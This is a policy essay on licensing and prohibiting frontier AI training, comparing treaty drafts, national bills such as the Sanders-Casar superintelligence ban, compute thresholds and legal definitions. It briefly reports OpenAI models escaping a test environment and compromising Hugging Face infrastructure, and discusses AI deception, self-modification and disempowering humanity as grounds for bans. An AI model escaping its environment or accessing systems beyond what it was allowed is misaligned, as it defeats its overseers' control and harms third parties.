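# Licensing and Prohibiting Frontier AI Training as a First Phase of International Control, and Its Enforcement through National Law

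## Licenses, bans and treaties: the background

Frontier AI training means training AI models at or near the largest scale or highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies do it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI some way behind. Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to restrict it because they fear that ever larger training runs will lead to superintelligence (AI that substantially exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. Under several of their plans, each country would first ban the most dangerous training and require a license for other large runs, and countries would later join their systems by treaty. As of December 2026, these plans are still drafts and bills, and the laws passed so far require much less.

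### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, and most of what it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers or later changes them substantially. For a language model, the weights start random. The training program feeds in a passage of text, the network predicts the next fragment of a word, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. Developers usually add later rounds in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

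Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per fragment of text, so a network with 200 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for a training license proposed in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's brief for American lawmakers. ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

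A good AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a single chip would take more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would take about twelve days at full speed, and perhaps a month at the speeds real runs reach. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into one data center, or a few closely linked ones, with a very large power supply.

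This makes training a plausible stage to regulate. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and a month-long run on ten thousand of them is hard to hide (the discussion of detection covers how hard). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) bases its whole scheme on this. It would limit training in FLOP, with compliance verified by tracking AI chips and checking what they are doing. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, goes further and describes chips that would perform only a licensed amount of training and then stop until they received new permission. Once the run is over, the weights are a file, and regulators have no comparable way to control them.

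### Four degrees of control

Reporting is the lightest form of regulation. The developer may do as it likes but has to inform an authority of certain facts. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires reports of serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the European AI Office and the public. The regulator learned of the escape after it had happened, which is normal under a reporting duty.

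Pre-release testing gives an authority access to a finished model before the public has it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US executive order issued in June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary version. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. How much control testing gives the authority depends on what follows a bad result. If the evaluator can block or reverse a release, testing becomes a form of licensing. In its commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts OpenAI's evaluator, which could not block a deployment, with the evaluator in a rival framework, which could block or reverse one.

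Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. The authority can refuse a license, attach conditions to it, or later withdraw it. ControlAI's proposal would require a developer planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP to first submit a plan for managing the risks, including procedures for shutting the system down.

Under a prohibition, developers cannot apply for permission as they can under licensing. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill has not become law. Licensing and prohibition can also be combined easily. ControlAI's brief proposes licensing training by size and separately banning superintelligence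 and AI systems that improve other AI systems, even when the model falls below every licensing threshold.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. These states are called its parties. Companies are not parties, so if a treaty forbids superintelligence and a company in a member state builds it anyway, the state may have breached the treaty, but the company has broken the law only if that state's own law forbids what it did. Draft treaties on AI therefore tend to give states two duties. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Article I obliges each party not to develop superintelligence and also to "prohibit and prevent" its development at home. To meet the second duty, a party would pass implementing legislation, the domestic statutes that create the offense,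 name an authority and set the penalties. Courts in some legal systems can apply certain treaty provisions directly (lawyers call these provisions self-executing), but a clause that requires states to prohibit something fairly clearly leaves the prohibition to them. An enforcement gap is whatever a treaty requires that national law fails to secure, and much of the debate about these plans concerns how large that gap would be.

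### From frontier licensing to "A Narrow Path"

Licensing powerful AI models became a mainstream idea in 2023, when OpenAI publicly advocated it. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) set out a cautious policy case for licensing. Anderljung and colleagues argued that it suits only the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate, and that imposing it on the systems of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also distinguished a license to deploy a model widely, which resembles licenses in other dangerous industries, from a license to develop one. They thought a deployment license might not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because someone can steal or leak a model before its release, so they suggested a development license as a possible complement. Most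 later proposals for training licenses rely on some form of that argument.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed starting with an international prohibition. Under his draft treaty, each party would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including military ones. Each party would also regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, and their developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Human-level AI and superintelligence would be prohibited regardless of the compute used. Miotti concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger and that dangerous systems will need less of it as algorithms improve, so the parties would review the thresholds every year. The treaty would require the parties to negotiate an international agency in good faith, but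 would not create one itself. Until they agreed on one, enforcement would depend almost entirely on their own laws.

Miotti later founded ControlAI, which published "A Narrow Path" in October 2024. The plan assumes that AI poses a risk of human extinction and proposes measures to address it. Its three phases are numbered from zero, so the "first phase" of national measures is Phase 0.

Phase 0, called Safety, consists of institutions, laws and policies that countries should adopt immediately to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to escape their environments, require models to stay bounded and predictable, and require strict licenses for models above a certain size. National regulators would do most of the enforcement, but a treaty would also help enforce the rules.

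Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep the restrictions from collapsing because of rivalry between states or because a government or private group ignores them. In Phase 2, Flourishing, humanity would use the time gained to build a science of intelligence, with reliable ways of measuring it, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. The plan aims for transformative AI under human control, so it does not give up powerful AI permanently.

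The 20 years are the plan's design target, conditional on "correct execution". A national law does not directly bind a developer in a country that never adopts one. The next section discusses whether it still makes sense to start with national law.

Other groups have since proposed variations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face audits, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. Scher and colleagues start from a coalition led by the United States and China. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* is closer to ControlAI in its order of steps, but it makes the national measure conditional. The American government would ask companies to stop new training runs above 10^27 FLOP and begin setting up oversight and licensing, while telling other countries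 that it might lift the pause if they refused to follow.

The proposed compute thresholds have changed considerably over time, and legal ceilings on training can differ by a factor of a thousand between proposals. Miotti's 2023 draft would have banned a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. ControlAI's brief would not require a license for the same run, and the limit in Aguirre's example is 10^27 FLOP, 200 times larger.

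### What the law requires in December 2026

No major jurisdiction appears to license AI training itself. Legislatures have mostly passed reporting and transparency requirements, and where governments hold something like a veto, it applies to the release of a finished model.

The best overview is *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It compares nine frameworks up to June 2026, including American state bills, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and two sets of company standards. All nine include duties for developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often in redacted form), assess the risks of their models, and take measures against those risks, but they do not share a licensing requirement. The study also found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones became law. A California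 bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not include this duty. (CSIS defines FLOP as operations per second, but the training thresholds it discusses are total operations.)

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, but it also works by imposing duties on developers.

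American federal policy is less clear. The June executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, a list broad enough to include training. The president probably could not have created such a license by executive order anyway. A commentary in Just Security argues that he would have needed authority from an existing or new statute, and LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation.

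Yet ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the events do look like a requirement for permission to release models, though not to train them, since both companies had already trained theirs. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which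 models it covers.

The answer is least certain for China. The James Madison Institute, an American opponent of licensing, describes a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may tell them. On this account, China tightly controls the release of AI products but does not restrict training. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in the United Kingdom, like those in the United States, have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

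## Why begin with national law, and what speaks against it

The case for starting with national law, as ControlAI's plan does, rests on four claims:

1. Dangerous training runs could happen within a few years.
2. A treaty would take too long to stop them.
3. A treaty would need national regulators, chip registers and criminal offenses, and countries can create those now.
4. A country that has already bound itself is more credible when it asks others to do the same.

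### The case for going first

Nobody knows when a training run will become dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues) cites independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown. The best objection to the early dates is that they are guesses about something nobody has built, and Scher and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how far away automated research is. Still, the early end of the range probably matters most to a legislature, because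 a law passed after the dangerous run cannot prevent it.

Treaties are slow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes researchers who think a treaty is infeasible in the near future because of geopolitical competition, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the work of negotiating and ratifying one. But national law can be slow too. Anthony Aguirre notes in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into effect. At that pace, a bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect in mid-2030. The AI Act may be an unfair example, since many governments had to agree to it. A single government can act within days if it already has the legal powers, as the United States did in 2026 when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. A serious enough crisis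 would speed up national legislation, and presumably a treaty as well.

The claim about regulators and registers is the most solid of the four. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, each party would create or empower a domestic agency and pass the laws needed to penalize forbidden research. Owners of all but the smallest clusters of AI chips would have to declare them to domestic authorities, who could check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records. A country could begin all this without a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which favors a treaty, also recommends that countries start early with security audits of developers, incident reporting, and rules requiring cloud companies to know who rents their chips.

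However, none of this requires a ban. Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take today, including tracking chips, sharing information between AI companies and officials, and setting up a government team to assess models. The list does not include banning or licensing large training runs. There is also some risk that governments will build a national system around the wrong threshold. ControlAI would license training above 10^25 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would prohibit it above 10^24. A national register that covered only runs above the higher threshold would miss some that Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid.

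The claim about credibility is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. If the American government asks China to stop while American companies carry on, the request looks like an attempt to hold back a rival. A domestic law that restricted American companies would make it more believable. The historical record of countries acting first is mixed. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in early 1987.

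Going first also gives up bargaining leverage. Once American companies stop, China has much of what it might have made concessions for. Aguirre's conditional pause keeps some of that leverage, but it is a weaker signal because everyone knows it may end.

### What a unilateral pause would cost

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up.

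A more recent figure is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight, was 177 days behind.

Scher and colleagues predict what would happen between two countries if the leader stopped, while Raschka counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. Raschka's 93-day figure reflects China's progress only because the best open-weight model happens to be Chinese. It leaves out any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed, which would make the national gap smaller, and any unreleased American model, which would make it larger.

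Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may make the models that are behind look better than they are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months.

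With a gap of three to ten months, a unilateral pause by the leading country would delay frontier AI by roughly the same amount. Suppose the second-placed country is six months behind and keeps up its pace. It catches up six months after the leader stops, and sets the frontier from then on. The world reaches each later level of capability about six months later than it would have, and the country that paused has lost its lead. The delay could be longer, since a follower with nobody to copy may slow down, or shorter if the follower hires the leader's idle researchers.

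Six months might matter a great deal if the next training run were the dangerous one, but it is very little compared with the 20 years that ControlAI wants to secure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, calls a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient" because solving the problem of control may take years. It also warns that if only some countries join, careful developers will slow down while reckless ones race ahead, which could make a catastrophe more likely. This warning counts against a national ban, even though the team wants superintelligence banned everywhere.

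The American lead is also shorter than the time other countries would need to pass matching laws. Even if China or the EU took only one year to do so, an American pause would, by most estimates, have used up the lead by then.

Companies could also leave a country that restricts training. Keep the Future Human proposes prohibiting AI development mainly at the international level, because developers can generally get around a local ban by relocating. The MIRI team is more concerned about researchers moving than companies. It argues that relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, and that if even a few of them moved to a country outside an agreement, programs there would gain disproportionately.

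The risk that companies will move abroad to avoid a ban is more serious for some countries than for others. A researcher can move in a week, but moving a large data center takes longer. American companies design most AI chips, so the United States could combine a ban with export controls that make relocation difficult. Britain has much less control over the chip supply and would have to rely on other governments to turn away companies that left.

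### Opposition in Washington

These objections came up when Sanders and Casar presented their bill in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

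That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address the worry about foreign competitors. Strict safety rules for domestic airlines do not let a foreign airline build something that endangers everyone. Elsewhere, the bill does address this worry by requiring its new AI department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence, though the domestic pause would not have to wait for them.

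President Trump rejects both national restraint and a treaty. At the UN General Assembly on September 22, he said that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He did say the Justice Department would watch AI closely. He also described AI as a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was ahead of China "by a lot".

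Published measurements put the American lead at months. If Trump is right that it is large, a temporary American pause would be less damaging than its opponents suggest, because the country could stop for a while and still be ahead. If the lead is small, the competitive objection is stronger. In either case, those who want a ban would still have their main fear, that nobody would control the superintelligence that won the race.

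Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and had called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media. Scher and colleagues themselves supply much of a more careful case against a ban. They concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. An opponent can point out that most of these drawbacks are close to certain, while the catastrophe a ban is meant to prevent is a forecast.

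Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least that chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. Anyone who accepts such an estimate has a strong reason to want superintelligence stopped, but could still vote against a unilateral ban because it might not reduce the risk by much. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, seems to hold a similar view. Roll Call reports that he praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach", having earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

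As long as Trump holds to his position, Congress could enact a national ban only with enough votes to override a veto. Roytburg reports that leaders of more than 20 other countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures before the General Assembly, but neither the United States nor China supported them. Most of the countries readiest to restrict frontier training therefore host little of it.

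### Three possible orders

A government that starts with national law, as in ControlAI's plan, needs nobody else's consent. It gets a working regulator early and can correct mistakes before a treaty makes them harder to fix. The drawback is the one measured above.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* gives three reasons for putting a treaty first. First, the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require international cooperation. Second, AI can do harm across borders. Third, without an agreement, competition pushes each state to neglect safety. The third reason is the strongest, because it explains why a government that fears superintelligence might still refuse to stop alone. But a treaty-first plan restrains nobody during the negotiations, and it has to include the United States and China to be effective. Its supporters also concede that governments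 may act only in response to concrete harm.

Scher and colleagues sketch a third order, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It has six stages:

- The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
- They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the data centers behind them, and notify each other before major training runs.
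- They negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
- The full agreement takes effect, with its ban on large training runs.
- Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and preparing society for it.
- They build it, with safety and coordination mechanisms still in place.

Arms control has often developed in a similar way, with governments exchanging information before giving anything up. Each step is small enough that a suspicious government might take it, and each gives the other side some evidence of good faith. But the sketch has no dates, and large training runs remain legal through the first three stages. If those stages took five years, the ban would take effect in late 2031, within the range of dates the same paper cites for automated AI research.

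In all three orders, countries can start tracking chips and building regulators at home straight away. The orders differ in when the ban takes effect, and the evidence is against a long unilateral ban. A country with a lead of three to ten months would lose it while waiting for a treaty that takes years. National registers, reporting duties and perhaps licenses are easier to defend as a first step, because a country would lose much less of its lead if no others followed.

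### A law that waits for other countries

A legislature could also pass the ban now but have it take effect only when an official certifies that certain other countries, above all China, have enacted equivalent bans. The statute would still create the regulator and the register immediately.

American law has a precedent for making a rule depend on what foreign governments do. The Tariff Act of 1890 required the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries whose own tariffs he found unreasonable, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Field v. Clark* (1892). Similarly, some treaties enter into force only after a set number of countries ratify them.

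A ban that takes effect only when rival countries pass their own almost completely answers the objection that a country falls behind by stopping first. The United States would also still have its own halt to offer in negotiations, because China could bring the American ban into effect by passing one itself. This offer would be more specific than one made in a speech, and harder to withdraw.

The condition gives every country named in it a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states and has never entered into force because several have not ratified. A shorter list would be easier to satisfy but would leave developers more places to go. The official would also have to decide what counts as equivalent. A Chinese statute with the right words and no inspections might satisfy a badly drafted condition, and the American ban would then bind companies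 in return for very little. A conditional ban also does nothing to stop a dangerous training run before the condition is met, and preventing such runs was the reason for starting with national law.

Aguirre's revocable pause, by contrast, begins immediately and ends if other countries refuse to join. A legislature could write that into a statute as an expiry date. The estimates of the lead suggest that a three-month pause would probably leave the United States level with China or slightly ahead. Three months is enough for leaders to meet and agree on a reciprocal pause, but hardly enough for other countries to legislate.

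### How a first phase ends

Plans for restricting AI usually describe how the restrictions would begin in more detail than how they would end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a country may leave early. This is a serious omission for AI, since nearly everyone who proposes a limit expects to relax it eventually.

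Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute by how accurately they track risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but does not track risk, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can prepare for a surge in training. An absence of AI accidents is only weak evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks risk best, but experts disagree on how much progress would be enough.

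Finke therefore recommends postponing the question while the limit is in force. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took roughly that long, so the notice period is meant to let members leave in time if an outside country began building one.

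Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder than Finke does. Their agreement has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Under Finke's terms, a country that changed its mind could be training again within months, which makes joining less frightening but the agreement less stable than under Scher and colleagues' terms.

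A fixed limit in FLOP also becomes less strict as algorithms improve, possibly quickly. Keep the Future Human cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for frontier models fell at that rate, and the limit stayed unchanged for Finke's five years, it would end up permitting models that would have taken about 100 times the limit to train at the start.

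Both exit plans assume that a treaty already exists. A purely national phase is easier to end, since a later legislature can repeal the law without notifying anyone, but it can also end without leading to a treaty. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, but would pause other advanced AI only until the new department existed and had issued its safety rules. American companies could then resume under those rules even if no other country had agreed to anything. A law meant as the first phase of international control would need to link the national phase to a treaty, for instance by keeping a limit on the largest training runs until a treaty replaced it or the legislature voted to stop waiting for one.

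## How a ban on training can be worded: by outcome, by capability or by compute

A law that limits training has to state which training it limits. A ban by outcome forbids anyone to build superintelligence, the outcome it is meant to prevent. A ban by capability lists abilities that no AI system may have, such as the ability to improve other AI systems. A ban by compute forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of operations.

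A good definition would let a developer tell before training starts whether a run is lawful. It would also let a prosecutor prove a violation with evidence a court can understand, and it would cover the dangerous systems without covering many harmless ones. No single definition so far does all of this, so most drafts combine two or more definitions.

### Banning the outcome

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, 2026, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers an AI system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields or kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

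The bill itself (S. 5493 in the Senate) followed on September 23, and press accounts suggest that its first part is narrower. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call describes AI that exceeds human cognition across domains, and Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. None of them uses the word "match". All three are journalists' paraphrases, and they differ on how many domains a system must surpass humans in, which a court would need to know.

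Dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day as the summary, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the first wording would have covered a product already on the market.

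Whether the models of late 2026 fall under "exceeds" depends on which humans the law uses as the comparison. The best models outperform the average adult at most written tasks, so they arguably qualify already by that standard. They probably do not yet qualify if the comparison is with trained professionals. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that, as of August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. The rest still needed closer human involvement, even though AI companies have strong reasons to automate this work. But the figure had been 1% five months earlier, so a developer could not rely for long on the defense that its models fall short of professionals.

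The second part of the definition is much harder to meet. Nobody has shown that any current model could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The September 3 phrase about undermining the US government would be easier to meet, since a hostile state might do that using a model that is good at hacking. Cappelletti's account of the introduced bill mentions only the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

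Other drafts use different definitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses only a version of the second part, counting an AI as a superintelligence if its superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition in S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill on testing advanced AI, includes both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to a summary by the bill tracker Congress Docket.

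A criminal lawyer would object that, under any of these definitions, a developer cannot know in advance whether it is breaking the law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute as too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if prosecutors have no real standard to apply. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and guess how risky it was. A judge deciding whether a planned neural network "could" disempower humanity would be in a similar position, with less experience to draw on. The Court also said that laws applying a risk standard to what a defendant actually did are generally acceptable, and experts can test a model that already exists. The objection is therefore strongest at the training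 stage, which the law is supposed to control.

Proving that a system can destroy humanity would also be difficult. The only conclusive evidence would be the destruction itself, so both sides would have to rely on expert witnesses who disagree. Prosecutors could charge a company with attempting to build superintelligence before any existed, but they would usually have to prove that the company intended to build it. Many AI companies say publicly that this is their goal, though they would presumably stop saying so once it was a crime.

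Sanders and Casar's bill avoids part of this problem because its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Recklessness roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. It is easier to prove than intent, but engineers could then go to prison for crossing a limit when they could not tell where it was.

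Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, if a developer exceeds the training limits without authorization, the parties presume that it was trying to create superintelligence. This may work between governments, but an American criminal statute could not simply copy it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury to presume a defendant's intent, because the prosecution has to prove it. Congress would instead have to make exceeding the limit a crime in itself, and prosecutors would then not need the definition of superintelligence.

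The advantage of banning the outcome is that the ban covers any method of building superintelligence, including methods that nobody has invented yet and that may need few chips. Scher and colleagues worry that a treaty banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to look for other methods. Even if an outcome definition makes a poor criminal offense, it is therefore useful in a treaty's statement of purpose and as a basis for updating narrower rules.

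### Banning capabilities

ControlAI's brief contains four prohibitions, which would apply to models of any size. One is an outcome ban much like those above, under which AI must not surpass human intelligence "in general tasks". The others concern AIs that improve AIs, AIs that break out of their environment, and "unbounded" AIs.

The rule against AIs improving AIs would stop any AI system from building or upgrading another, "particularly those not directly written by humans". That qualification barely narrows the rule, since nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand. Taken literally, the rule would apply to a programmer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in a training program, and by the figures in GovAI's analysis, Anthropic would be breaking it every day.

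The rule against breakout prohibits AI systems from escaping their designated environments or accessing external systems or networks. The regulator could forbid even authorized access if it judged the degree or scope unsafe. An escape happens on a particular date and usually leaves traces in server logs, so a prosecutor could prove it fairly easily. OpenAI's models would have broken this rule when they escaped into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. But the rule applies only after an escape, and a court cannot punish a model, so a statute would have to specify what the developer should have done to prevent the escape.

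ControlAI calls an AI unbounded if its developer cannot show what it will and will not be able to do. The developer would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. (The sentence in the brief contains a stray negative, so as printed it would forbid exactly the systems that have a good safety case. This is obviously a slip, but it would be a serious error in a statute.) This prohibition works more like a license, because some authority has to read the safety case and decide whether to accept it.

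Sanders and Casar's bill goes further. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, including inside the company that made it. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

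Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that today's leading models already have such traits. The sponsors would find that hard to deny, because their own press release, which Reason quotes, says that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Whether current models "greatly accelerate" research is more debatable. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. A court might or might not consider a doubling great. But the word "automate" has no such qualifier, and the capacity to deceive humans is even easier to show, since any model that can bluff in a card game has it.

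If Reason is right, the temporary pause on advanced AI would matter much less than it appears, because the permanent ban would cover the most advanced models as soon as it took effect, unless their developers could remove the forbidden abilities. Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise such removals, but no developer knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a language model and be sure that it is gone.

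A more serious problem with banning training by capability is that developers mostly find out what a model can do by testing it after they have made it. They can predict fairly well how a network's average error will fall as a training run gets larger, but it is much harder to predict when the model will be able to, say, find security flaws in software. Scher and colleagues say the field lacks reliable methods for predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear. A developer acting in good faith could therefore commit a crime and find out only after the run is finished.

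Once the weights exist, the law has to control a file. Scher and colleagues consider this much worse than stopping earlier, because governments would have to control what people run on their chips as well as what they train, which requires more invasive inspections.

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by requiring tests during the training run. The developer would save a copy of the model at fixed points, such as each time the total computation doubled, test it, and stop training if it scored above a set threshold. The crime would be skipping a test or continuing after the model exceeded the threshold, both of which leave records. A developer would know its duties before starting, though not whether it would be able to finish.

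This works only as well as the tests do. A good score proves that a model has an ability, but a model with that ability may still score badly if the testers did not find the right instructions or tools to bring it out. Developers with money at stake would have little reason to look hard for such abilities, so the authority would have to write the tests itself or appoint someone to do so. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the September 3 summary would cover abilities that a test missed, but it would also make the definition less certain again.

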